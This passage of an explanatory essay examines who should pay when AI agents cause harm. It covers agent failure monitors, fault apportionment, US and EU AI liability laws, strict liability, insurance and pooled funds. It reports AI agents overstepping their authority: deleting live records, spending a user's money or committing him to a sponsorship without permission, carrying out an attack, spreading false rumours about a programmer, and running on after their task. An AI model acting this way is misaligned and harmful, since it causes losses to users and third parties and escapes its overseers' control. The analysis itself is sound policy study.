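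Even with a good ranking, the warning may also come late. Huang and colleagues set the alarm to go off in about 10 per cent of successful runs. It went off with more than three steps left in only 0.7 per cent of failed runs on WebArena, 3.9 per cent on SkillsBench, 17.8 per cent on TerminalBench and 19.2 per cent on τ²-Bench. So Hu and colleagues' claim that monitors find risky moments "early enough to support intervention" holds for fewer than one in five failed runs, even on the best benchmark. A warning one step before a deletion could still help if something stopped the agent automatically, but a person would have little time to react.

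To make the monitor easier to inspect, the researchers also extracted a simpler version with a limited number of states. After each step, a run is in one of these states, and each state has a risk figure that estimates how likely a run in that state is to be about to fail. The WebArena version has 29 states, including these:

| State | Risk | Moments in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Early return to the home page | 0.857 | 544 |
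| Explicit error message | 0.548 | 40 |
| Repeated clicking | 0.518 | 595 |
| Search for the wrong thing | 0.510 | 643 |
| Switch to an outside search engine | 0.434 | 276 |
| Early scrolling and clicking | 0.342 | 379 |
| Entering a username | 0.099 | 139 |
| Search that fits the task | 0.038 | 90 |

The researchers call the first six warning states. But about 36 per cent of all moments in the WebArena test were close to failure, so early scrolling and clicking were no riskier than average. The simpler version was also much less accurate, scoring 0.649. One person named the states after looking at examples, and Huang and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that people can interpret them.

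A warning state can occur even when nobody did anything wrong. On τ²-Bench, one warning state, with a risk of 0.337, covers requests that company policy does not allow, such as adding insurance after a booking. The agent refuses or transfers the customer, which may be what the deployer wanted.

Hu and colleagues use two of the WebArena states to show how to fill in the tensor. They attribute the search for the wrong thing to a tool maker that failed to specify what the agent should retrieve, and enter this under Standards and Practice. They attribute the switch to an outside search engine to a platform operator that failed to restrict where the agent could go, and enter this under Regulation and Professionalism. The agent's developer gets some responsibility under Standards for not testing the components together, and the user gets almost none.

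These attributions are guesses about the cause. The agent may have searched for the wrong thing because the tool maker set no limits, but a weakness in the model or a confusing instruction could have produced the same log. The example also has no numerical entries or weights and doesn't identify a particular harm, so nobody could calculate a share from it.

Causal contribution is a difference between two probabilities, and the monitor at best estimates one of them, the probability that the run will fail if it continues as it is. Estimating the other would require changing one party's conduct and measuring how often the run still failed. The experiments did not include this step, nor did they involve scoring any party's responsibility or testing any weights. Huang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the states identify the root causes of failures.

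Failing at a task is also different from causing harm. The agent in the database case removed the duplicates, as the user had asked. An automatic check that tested only for remaining duplicates would have recorded a success, and a monitor trained on such checks would have had no basis for raising an alarm while the agent deleted the customer's live records.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which Hu and colleagues cite on causal evidence, came closer to measuring what the tensor needs. Three experts spent about 84 hours going through the 184 failures in its Who&When benchmark, looking for the mistake in each that, if corrected, would have turned the failed run into a successful one. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. Even where they were right, they had identified only an agent, so an investigator would still have to trace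 the mistake to a party in the deployment chain and decide how much that party should score on Standards or Regulation.

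## How does the law divide fault, and where do its rules choose between values?

Courts have long divided losses among careless parties, a practice lawyers call apportionment. In the United States, a jury usually assigns each party a percentage of fault, and a legal rule then turns the percentages into damages. The choice of rule can change what a victim receives more than the percentages do, and the facts of the accident don't determine which rule is right.

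### One verdict, three results

Suppose the model in the database case is sound and the customer sues for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The jury finds the customer 10 per cent at fault for keeping no copy of its records, the deployer 30 per cent and the tool maker 60 per cent. The tool maker is insolvent and can pay nothing.

The court needs one rule for the customer's own fault and another for the two companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main options in US law. Under comparative negligence, victims lose compensation only in proportion to their fault, so the customer is entitled to 900,000 dollars. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

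Under several liability, each company pays only its own percentage of the damages. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of them. A company that pays more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others, but a claim against an insolvent tool maker is worthless.

| Rules | Customer recovers | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence with several liability | $300,000 | $700,000 |
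| Comparative negligence with joint and several liability | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Several liability favours fairness to defendants, since none of them pays for another company's carelessness. But the customer, who was least at fault, loses the 600,000 dollars that the tool maker can't pay. Joint and several liability puts the victim's compensation first and moves the risk of the tool maker's insolvency to the deployer, which at least chose the tool. Contributory negligence reflects a strict idea of personal responsibility, in which only a blameless victim can recover anything, and few people would think it fits a customer who is 10 per cent at fault.

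One compromise, in the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, is to spread an insolvent party's share over everyone else at fault, including the victim. The customer and the deployer would split the missing 600,000 dollars in the ratio of 10 to 30, so the deployer would pay 750,000 in total. Another compromise, used in many states, is to set thresholds. In some states, victims recover nothing once their own fault reaches 50 per cent. In others, joint and several liability applies only to a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault, so the deployer would owe just 300,000.

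With a threshold, a small disagreement about fault can greatly change what a party owes. Suppose the customer is still 10 per cent at fault, and the jurors hesitate between 50 and 51 per cent for the deployer. If the threshold is 51 per cent, the deployer owes 500,000 dollars at 50 per cent fault and 900,000 at 51. If it owed only its own share in both cases, the extra percentage point would add 10,000 dollars.

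These rules also limit how far a set of weights can determine who pays. Under full joint and several liability, the customer has no reason to care whether the deployer's share is 5 per cent or 85, as long as the deployer can pay. Under contributory negligence, all that matters about the customer's own share is whether it is above zero. Parties that agree on every weight in the tensor would still have to decide who bears the loss when one of them is bankrupt.

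### A percentage for Tesla

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists two factors for dividing fault: the nature of each party's risky conduct, including what the party knew and intended, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. It doesn't assign weights to these factors, so the jury decides how to balance them, and it normally gives no reasons for its percentages.

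In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was looking for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction in 2019, killing one person and badly injuring another. In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, and because each party owed only its own percentage, Tesla owed about $43 million of that.

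The jury also ordered Tesla to pay 200 million dollars in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and were not divided by fault. That was almost five times what Tesla owed for its percentage of the fault. Tesla said it would appeal, and in early 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

The figure of 33 per cent is hard to use in predicting the next verdict, perhaps one about an agent and a careless user, because we don't know why the jurors chose it. They may have thought that the driver's distraction was the stronger cause, or that it was worse conduct than selling a system drivers could rely on too much.

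### New rules for AI in the United States

Legislators have begun to write rules specifically for AI. Some of these rules determine who pays for harm, while others only change what the parties may argue or what they must do before harm occurs.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Removes one defence |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Signed, starts on 1 January 2027 | Divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases |
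| SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | Discussion draft | Would make developers liable for some unintended actions |
| EU product liability directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Makes producers liable without fault |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, with important duties delayed | Sets duties for providers and deployers |
| EU AI liability directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made fault easier to prove |

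AB 316 addresses the responsibility gap by barring a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for damages in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that no human directed the attack. But it could argue that nobody could have expected the attack, or that a customer of Modal Labs was at fault for leaving access unsecured.

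The statute removes the excuse but does not guarantee that anyone pays. The legislative staff analysis *AB 316* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) warns that courts may struggle with foreseeability when systems behave unpredictably, and the statute does not change the law on foreseeability.

AB 316 may not change many outcomes. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) mentions no defendant who had successfully used the defence that the law forbids. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that AB 316 would stop defendants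 from presenting any evidence about an AI system, but an amendment in September 2025 clarified that it would not.

Colorado has gone further and chosen a rule for dividing fault. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault" when someone sues over unlawful discrimination and an automated system materially influenced the decision. The bill creates no new joint and several liability, so one party may not have to cover the other's share. If a hiring system's developer is 40 per cent at fault and its bankrupt deployer is 60 per cent at fault, a rejected applicant with losses of 200,000 dollars may recover only 80,000.

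Developers have extra protection because they are liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls other uses "off-label". If an employer ranks job applicants with a tool sold for scheduling interviews, the developer is not liable under this rule, however foreseeable the misuse was. Putting the developer's stated intention above foreseeability is a value choice, and it gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly.

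Deployers also gain protection, because a contract can't make one party cover damages for the other's own discriminatory conduct, though insurance is still allowed. In these cases, the clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts that make customers cover claims against the developer would be void to the extent that they covered the developer's own discrimination.

The bill's liability section gives no method for measuring relative fault, so judges and juries will have to decide how to weigh each party's fault. It also covers a narrow set of cases. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) says the affected decisions include employment, lending, housing, education, healthcare, insurance and public benefits, but the list does not include the deletion of a database.

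The start date of Colorado's new AI law is somewhat uncertain. xAI challenged the state's earlier AI law in court, and the suit led to a pause in enforcement before any ruling on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that the pending challenge could also delay the new law, but by late November the date had not moved. The state's attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations" of the law's disclosure and consumer rights rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding. Businesses may have little to fear at first, since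 the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and less than half a staff position for the work, though victims of discrimination can still sue under the older laws.

A federal draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, takes nearly the opposite view of intention. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The customer in the database case might benefit, because it was a third party and nobody intended the deletion. In early December, the draft had one Republican backer and no legal force. Rossini argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) that liability for agents still has important gaps, especially for model developers.

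### Europe's three routes

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, the first major revision of these rules since 1985, counts software as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that from 9 December 2026, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm a defect does to people, even if the company was not at fault, but not for money they lose. ActuIA contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

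The directive, numbered 2024/2853, also covers damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. If the agent deleted a family's photographs, the family might recover the cost of restoring them, but a business that lost $1 million in records would have to rely on contract or national negligence law. When several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. The EU has therefore chosen joint and several liability for private victims of defective products, while Colorado declined to extend it to victims of automated discrimination.

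The EU AI Act, by contrast, mainly sets duties in advance and backs them with fines. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, write technical documentation, build in event logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications and scoring borrowers as examples of high-risk uses. An agent that tidies a database would probably not count as high-risk.

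The Act's definitions can also change who is responsible. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, so a firm that builds an agent from somebody else's model and sells it may be the agent's provider. The business that uses the agent is the deployer.

For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice also divides responsibility inside the developer. Its signatories must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people assigned these tasks need enough staff, money, computing power and information. Dividing responsibility this way addresses the problem OpenAI described, where its leaders had not grasped what one of its teams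 saw in May. Naming an owner of the risk would have made someone answerable for informing those leaders, although that alone would not have informed them.

Neither the Act nor the code does much to help victims get compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive for this purpose in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

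The European Parliament is now split over reviving it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Two facts weaken her reply: a package of changes she steered through Parliament has just delayed a core part of the Act, and fines do not compensate people who are harmed. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

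Supporters of new rules want them to cover harm during testing, which became a practical concern after the Hugging Face incident. Product liability fits such accidents poorly because the company may not have put the system on the market yet. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses this gap with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who also wants responsibility divided more clearly along the deployment chain.

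### Can the law follow intentions?

These statutes differ on how much intention should count. Hilbert's account is organised around intention. It has five layers, from choosing what the system optimises for to watching for harm afterwards, and somebody makes deliberate choices at each one. Under this account, the more specifically a party intended the harmful output, the more responsibility it bears.

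Hilbert compares an AI system to a die. A manufacturer whose die can land on only one face knows the result in advance, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the range of possible results. If the same number coming up five times in a row would do damage, the maker could have foreseen this and should have chosen a safer design or warned the buyer. A clear warning may shift responsibility to the person who rolls. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped through training.

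The account then applies three questions to each party:

1. **Attribution.** Was the choice the party's own, and was its attitude to the harm one of purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence?
2. **Causation.** Did the choice help cause the harm, and was this category of harm foreseeable?
3. **Apportionment.** What share follows from the first two answers?

This approach fits the Hugging Face incident well. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but Hilbert thinks that unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal increases the responsibility of whoever set the goal. There is little need to ask the account's third question, since OpenAI made the choices at every important layer.

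The database case is harder because, if specific intentions alone determined responsibility, a blameless user would be the most responsible. The developer wanted an agent that completes tasks, the tool maker wanted a working delete command, and the deployer wanted a useful product. The user wanted the agent to delete duplicates from this database, which was the intention closest to what happened.

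Hilbert avoids this result because, when nobody intended the particular output, responsibility depends on what each party knew or should have known. That is sensible, but it leaves intention with little role in deciding who is responsible. For accidents, the account reduces to negligence, foreseeability and causation, which courts already used. Its contribution is to show that the chain of human choices does not break just because an agent selected the last step. It doesn't show that every choice in the chain was careless, and the user's choice was reasonable.

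The third question again requires weights. Suppose the developer was negligent and raised the probability of the loss by 40 percentage points, while the deployer was reckless and raised it by 20. One way to combine the answers is to multiply each contribution by a number for the party's attitude. If recklessness counts twice as much as negligence, the two companies owe 500,000 dollars each. If it counts three times as much, the deployer owes 600,000 and the developer 400,000. Hilbert offers no such numbers and recommends dividing shares by a rule, as courts have always done with fault. Where the contributions can't be separated, joint and several liability applies, and the loss of the records could well be such a case.

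Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, thinks American courts are converging on the idea that AI companies bear real responsibility. The four cases behind this claim used different doctrines and concerned social media, chatbots and hiring software. In one of them, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the jury awarded damages against Meta and Google over the design of their platforms. None of the four involved a chain of companies that had together made an agent's mistake possible.

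A rival approach is to find the moment when the agent left its task. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, gives the example of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. After he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but nobody had asked him about a sponsorship.

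Yao would let courts use the log of the exchange between human and agent to find such departures. If the human controls every step, the agent is just a tool. If the human sets the goal and the agent plans the steps, courts can borrow the rules for independent contractors, which depend on who controlled how the work was done. If the agent departs from anything the human could have endorsed, the law on employees who abandon their employer's business may apply, along with strict product liability.

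This works better than Hilbert's account for the user who asked for a tidy database, because a log would show that the user never authorised the deletion of live records. Yao also doubts that general foreseeability helps much in dividing fault. Every party can foresee that agents sometimes go wrong, which supports a duty of care for all of them but doesn't show who should pay more. Finding the moment of departure has a similar limit, because the developer and the deployer may still dispute which of them caused the first wrongful deletion even if the log identifies it.

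### Who has to prove it

A party's legal share of fault matters little if nobody can prove it. Claimants normally have to show that their version of events is more likely than not. Suppose 100 customers each lose 1 million dollars, and the evidence in each case shows a 40 per cent chance that a flaw in the model caused the loss. Every claim fails, although the flaw probably caused about 40 million dollars of damage. If the law instead presumes that the flaw caused each loss and the developer can't disprove it, the developer pays all 100 million, including about 60 million for losses the flaw did not cause.

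So setting the burden of proof means deciding whether it is worse to leave victims unpaid or to make innocent companies pay. There is a good argument for putting more of the burden on companies, since they hold most of the evidence and can produce more. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to test its model, testing became worthwhile once victims had more than a 40 per cent chance of winning. A presumption in victims' favour could raise their chances above that level.

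For harms of a foreseeable kind, Hilbert proposes that the company should have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For chains of companies, Hilbert points to American law on cleaning up toxic waste, where a polluter that wants to pay only part of the cost has to show that the harm can be divided. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch wants smaller changes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, and he thinks medical malpractice law already deals with similar problems of causation.

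Under the EU's product liability directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

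This weakens the incentive to keep secrets, but a company that never recorded its agent's actions may have little to disclose. Duties to keep records therefore matter as much as duties to disclose them. The AI Act imposes some record-keeping duties for high-risk systems. In the US Senate, Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would require consumer agents to keep records of what they do and to act only within a documented authorisation that the user can withdraw.

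### When agents hire other agents

Missing records do the most damage when one agent passes work to others. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes a coordinating agent built by company X that hands a task to an agent built by Y, which calls a third built by Z. The harm may come from how the three interact, and no human chose the combination.

Existing doctrines fit such a chain badly. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts, but here an agent assembled the "product" while running. Rules about employers require someone who authorised the work, but the deployer may not know that Z's agent was involved. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming their agents' autonomy, but it does not divide the loss among them. Courts could treat the companies as joint wrongdoers, but to divide the fault they would need to know what passed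 between the agents, and most systems don't record enough to show that.

Srinivasan recommends that regulators require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because even with a perfect log, no one can trace an anonymous agent's actions to someone who can pay compensation. Technical standards for both are under development, but companies have no general legal duty to use them.

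Legislators would still have to choose how to divide the loss, and Srinivasan lists three options. Joint and several liability would protect the customer best but could make Z pay for everything because it is the richest. Proportional fault would be fairer to Z but would leave the customer to cover the share of any company that is bankrupt or can't be found. The third option is to presume that X, whose agent chose the other agents, is primarily responsible unless it can prove otherwise. X may have done nothing worse than Y or Z, but it is the easiest to identify. It would also need good logs to rebut the presumption, which would give it a reason to refuse to work with agents that keep none.

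## Would it be better to hold one party liable for everything?

One of Srinivasan's options was to presume that company X is responsible unless it can prove otherwise. A stricter law would name one party in advance and make it pay the victim in full, whoever was at fault.

The main argument for such a rule is that dividing responsibility costs too much. In February 2025, OpenAI's early agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, an incident that Haykel describes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). Nobody would hire an expert to divide the responsibility for that. Even in the database case, the costs could use up much of the compensation. Suppose that proving fault against three companies costs the customer 400,000 dollars and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. On average, the customer ends up with

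0.6 × 1,000,000 − 400,000 = 200,000 dollars.

If it only had to prove that the agent deleted the records, it might spend $50,000, win almost every time and keep about $950,000.

Much of the cost arises because each company can blame another. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, describes a hypothetical man with a bionic arm who drives off the road and dies. He may have steered badly, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced it badly. In a textbook case, two hunters fire at the same moment and one of them hits a third person, but nobody knows which. It seems fair to hold both hunters liable because both did the same dangerous thing, but the arm's maker and the technician may have done nothing wrong. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect full damages from any one liable party, but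 only after someone has found out who is liable.

### Making the deployer pay

Bertolini proposes holding a single operator strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. The operator is the company that controls the system and profits from it, and is usually the last one to deal with the victim. In the database case, that is the deployer. It could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful, only by pointing to something like a natural disaster or perhaps to a reckless victim. Because the deployer would know in advance that it has to pay, it could buy insurance and pass the cost on to its customers through slightly higher prices. Bertolini proposes this only for high-risk systems, so covering an agent that tidies a database would probably require a broader rule.

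Strict liability also removes the reward for ignorance described earlier, because a company has to pay whether or not it looked for dangers. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* makes this point.

The post itself, written soon after the Hugging Face incident, proposes treating whoever deploys a model as if they had taken the model's actions. This resembles vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for wrongs that its employees commit at work. Treating the agent as an employee is more lenient than strict liability. If the live records looked so much like duplicates that a careful human assistant would have deleted them too, the assistant would not have been negligent, and the employer would owe nothing.

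Under the post's proposal, companies would also face criminal charges based on the AI's intentions. One commenter objected that a man whose dog bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that the law shouldn't treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. This objection is good even if the company should pay for everything, because criminal charges express blame.

Existing law may not support the comparison with employees. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a new liability regime. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce's reasoning starts from the premise that AI systems are not legal persons and cannot be liable. Vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by another person, so legislators or judges would have to treat the agent as if it could commit one. Another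 limit, in Hilbert's view, is that an employer's liability fits the deployer well but does not clearly reach the developer whose training shaped the agent.

It is unclear who the "employer" is. In the post's examples, it is whoever runs the model, such as Google for its own Gemini or a private person for a downloaded model. If the deployer in the database case rents a model that runs under the developer's control, the post's rule might make the developer liable, while Bertolini's would still make the deployer liable.

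If only the deployer is liable, the developer has little financial reason to fix its model. Bertolini replies that the deployer can sue the developer afterwards, and that a deployer that has paid many victims for the same flaw has more reason to sue than any single victim. But the standard contract described earlier caps what the deployer could recover at 60,000 dollars, so legislators would also have to override such caps.

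Bertolini also finds no evidence that product liability makes companies invest more in safety, and thinks that reputation and safety regulation do more. However, the study reports that few victims sued under the EU's old product liability directive and even fewer won. The directive seldom made companies pay, so it could hardly have changed their behaviour, and its record is weak evidence about a rule that would make them pay nearly every time.

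### Making the developer pay

If the developer paid for everything, the deployer would lose its financial reason to keep a backup, which was the easiest way to save the records. The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) is meant to avoid this problem. It would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only if the AI did something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it. The developer would also not be liable if the conduct resulted from negligence by the user or by a company that had modified the system or built an agent around it.

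In the database case, the court would therefore have to examine how careful the deployer had been, which strict liability was supposed to avoid. The exception also appears to be all or nothing, so if the deployer's slight carelessness led to the deletion, the developer might owe nothing under the bill, and the customer would have to pursue a ten-person firm instead. A committee held the bill for further study in March 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

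A New York bill, still in committee in January 2026, would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the system (summarized in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025)). There is a good reason to treat these people differently, because they may have had no chance to weigh the risk. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a patient who doesn't know that the hospital is using AI. The customer in the database case is closer to the patient. Herbosch nevertheless thinks that ordinary liability law needs only limited changes.

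### Insurance and pooled funds

Whoever the law makes liable must be able to pay. A small deployer may go bankrupt, and another commenter on the forum post noted that a person could set up a limited company just to run an agent, keeping their own money safe. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would deal with both problems.

In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability with compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. Bertolini explains that the proposal capped compensation at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage and some economic losses. Victims of the same accident would have shared the capped amount, so two firms that each lost property worth 1 million euros would have received 500,000 each. Bertolini objects that one cap cannot suit both a smart-home device and a driverless car.

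Insurance can also give a deployer with few assets better incentives. In the earlier example, a deployer with only 200,000 dollars had little reason to pay 20,000 a year for a confirmation step that cut the yearly chance of losing the records from 5 to 1 per cent. If it must insure the whole 1 million, a premium equal to the average loss would be 50,000 dollars a year without the step and 10,000 with it. The step would then save the deployer 40,000 dollars a year in premiums, more than the 20,000 it costs. But this works only if the insurer can check that the step is switched on. If every deployer pays the same premium, this one saves 20,000 dollars a year by switching it off. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their coverage, so legislators might have to find insurers willing to sell the policies.

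A pooled fund goes further, because the victim doesn't need to identify a liable party. Haykel's main model is the American programme for vaccine injuries, which is funded by the industry and has paid out over 4 billion dollars since the 1980s. A fund for AI agents would check only that the harm happened and that the fund covers that kind of harm. The customer would probably get its money sooner than through a trial, although a fixed scale of payments might not cover the full 1 million.

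Nuclear law combines a single liable party with a shared pool. International conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. In the United States, operators must buy private insurance, and if the damage exceeds that coverage, they all contribute to a common pool. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The effect would be weaker among thousands of deployers of AI agents, who know little about one another.

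Haykel identifies three difficulties with a fund for AI agents. Nobody has enough data on accidents to set the contributions, companies may take less care if the fund pays for their mistakes, and the safest companies may leave if membership is voluntary. Suppose one developer causes average losses of $1 million a year, another causes $9 million, and each pays $5 million a year into the fund. The safer developer would save an average of $4 million a year by leaving and paying for its own accidents. Compulsory membership would keep it in the fund, but it would then subsidise its more dangerous competitor.

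The American oil spill fund offers a way to keep companies careful. It compensates victims when the polluter can't or won't pay, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Haykel also suggests starting with a narrow trial, such as a fund for unauthorised payments by financial AI agents.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

All of these rules except the pooled fund assume that someone responsible for the agent can be identified. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose sorting agents by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. They took the idea from medieval English law, which, as Farrar explains, regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. Most of the examples below come from Weinstock's interview in the Harvard Gazette, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

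| Class | Danger | Accountable owner? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

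The agent in the database case is a "pit bull" in Farrar's scheme, since it could destroy records worth $1 million and could be traced to several known companies. But a dog usually has one owner, whereas this agent has a developer, a tool maker and a deployer. Farrar mentions the liability of both hospitals and manufacturers in this category. The scheme can therefore show that somebody should pay without showing which company.

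The classification can be controversial. Farrar describes the Hugging Face incident as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI trained and ran the agents involved, so they were more like escaped pit bulls. Calling them wolves would suit OpenAI because it would suggest that nobody owned them.

Strict liability can't help if there is nobody to sue. Weinstock worries that this may happen with long chains of agents that nobody can trace back to a person, and with forgotten agents that keep running after their task is over. Weinstock suggests that websites could require agents to identify their owners, as a dog's collar does. A bank would turn away any agent that did not, while an online shop might let it browse but not buy. A pooled fund could compensate the victims of agents that got through anyway.

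### When blame falls on the nearest employee

Even if a company pays for the harm, the public may blame the person who was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone if they had little control over the automated system that failed. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

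In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators made the wrong decision partly because their instruments misled them. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. A valve had also jammed open, and managers had let a known problem with a clogged pipe continue for weeks.

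Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning went silent at the steepest angles and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots.

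A law that holds a single party responsible can make this worse if that party is the person at the controls. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this rule even though software now does most of the flying.

Elish writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and a few famous accidents can't show how common crumple zones are. One exception is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents.

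An employee who has to approve an agent's actions could easily become one. Suppose the deployer in the database case had a clerk who approved hundreds of deletions a day, including the one that caused the harm. If the deployer is strictly liable, proving that the clerk was careless would not reduce what it owes the customer, though the deployer might still fire the clerk to protect its reputation. Under the Rhode Island bill, the developer could escape liability by proving that the deployer had been negligent, so the developer's lawyers would have a strong reason to blame the clerk.

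### Who pays in the end

Choosing a single payer means deciding which ground for responsibility matters most. Bertolini would have the operator pay because it has control and makes a profit. Someone who mainly wants the customer to be compensated might choose the richest company instead, and someone who thinks companies should pay only when they deserve to would object to any rule that makes a careful company pay for harm caused by a careless one.

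The party that pays the customer may not bear the loss in the end, because contracts can move it. With the standard terms described earlier, and leaving the tool maker aside, the rules could have these results in the database case:

| Rule | Who pays the customer | Who may bear the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the deployer | Deployer | Deployer, less at most 60,000 dollars from the developer |
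| Strict liability of the developer | Developer | Deployer, if it agreed to cover claims against the developer |
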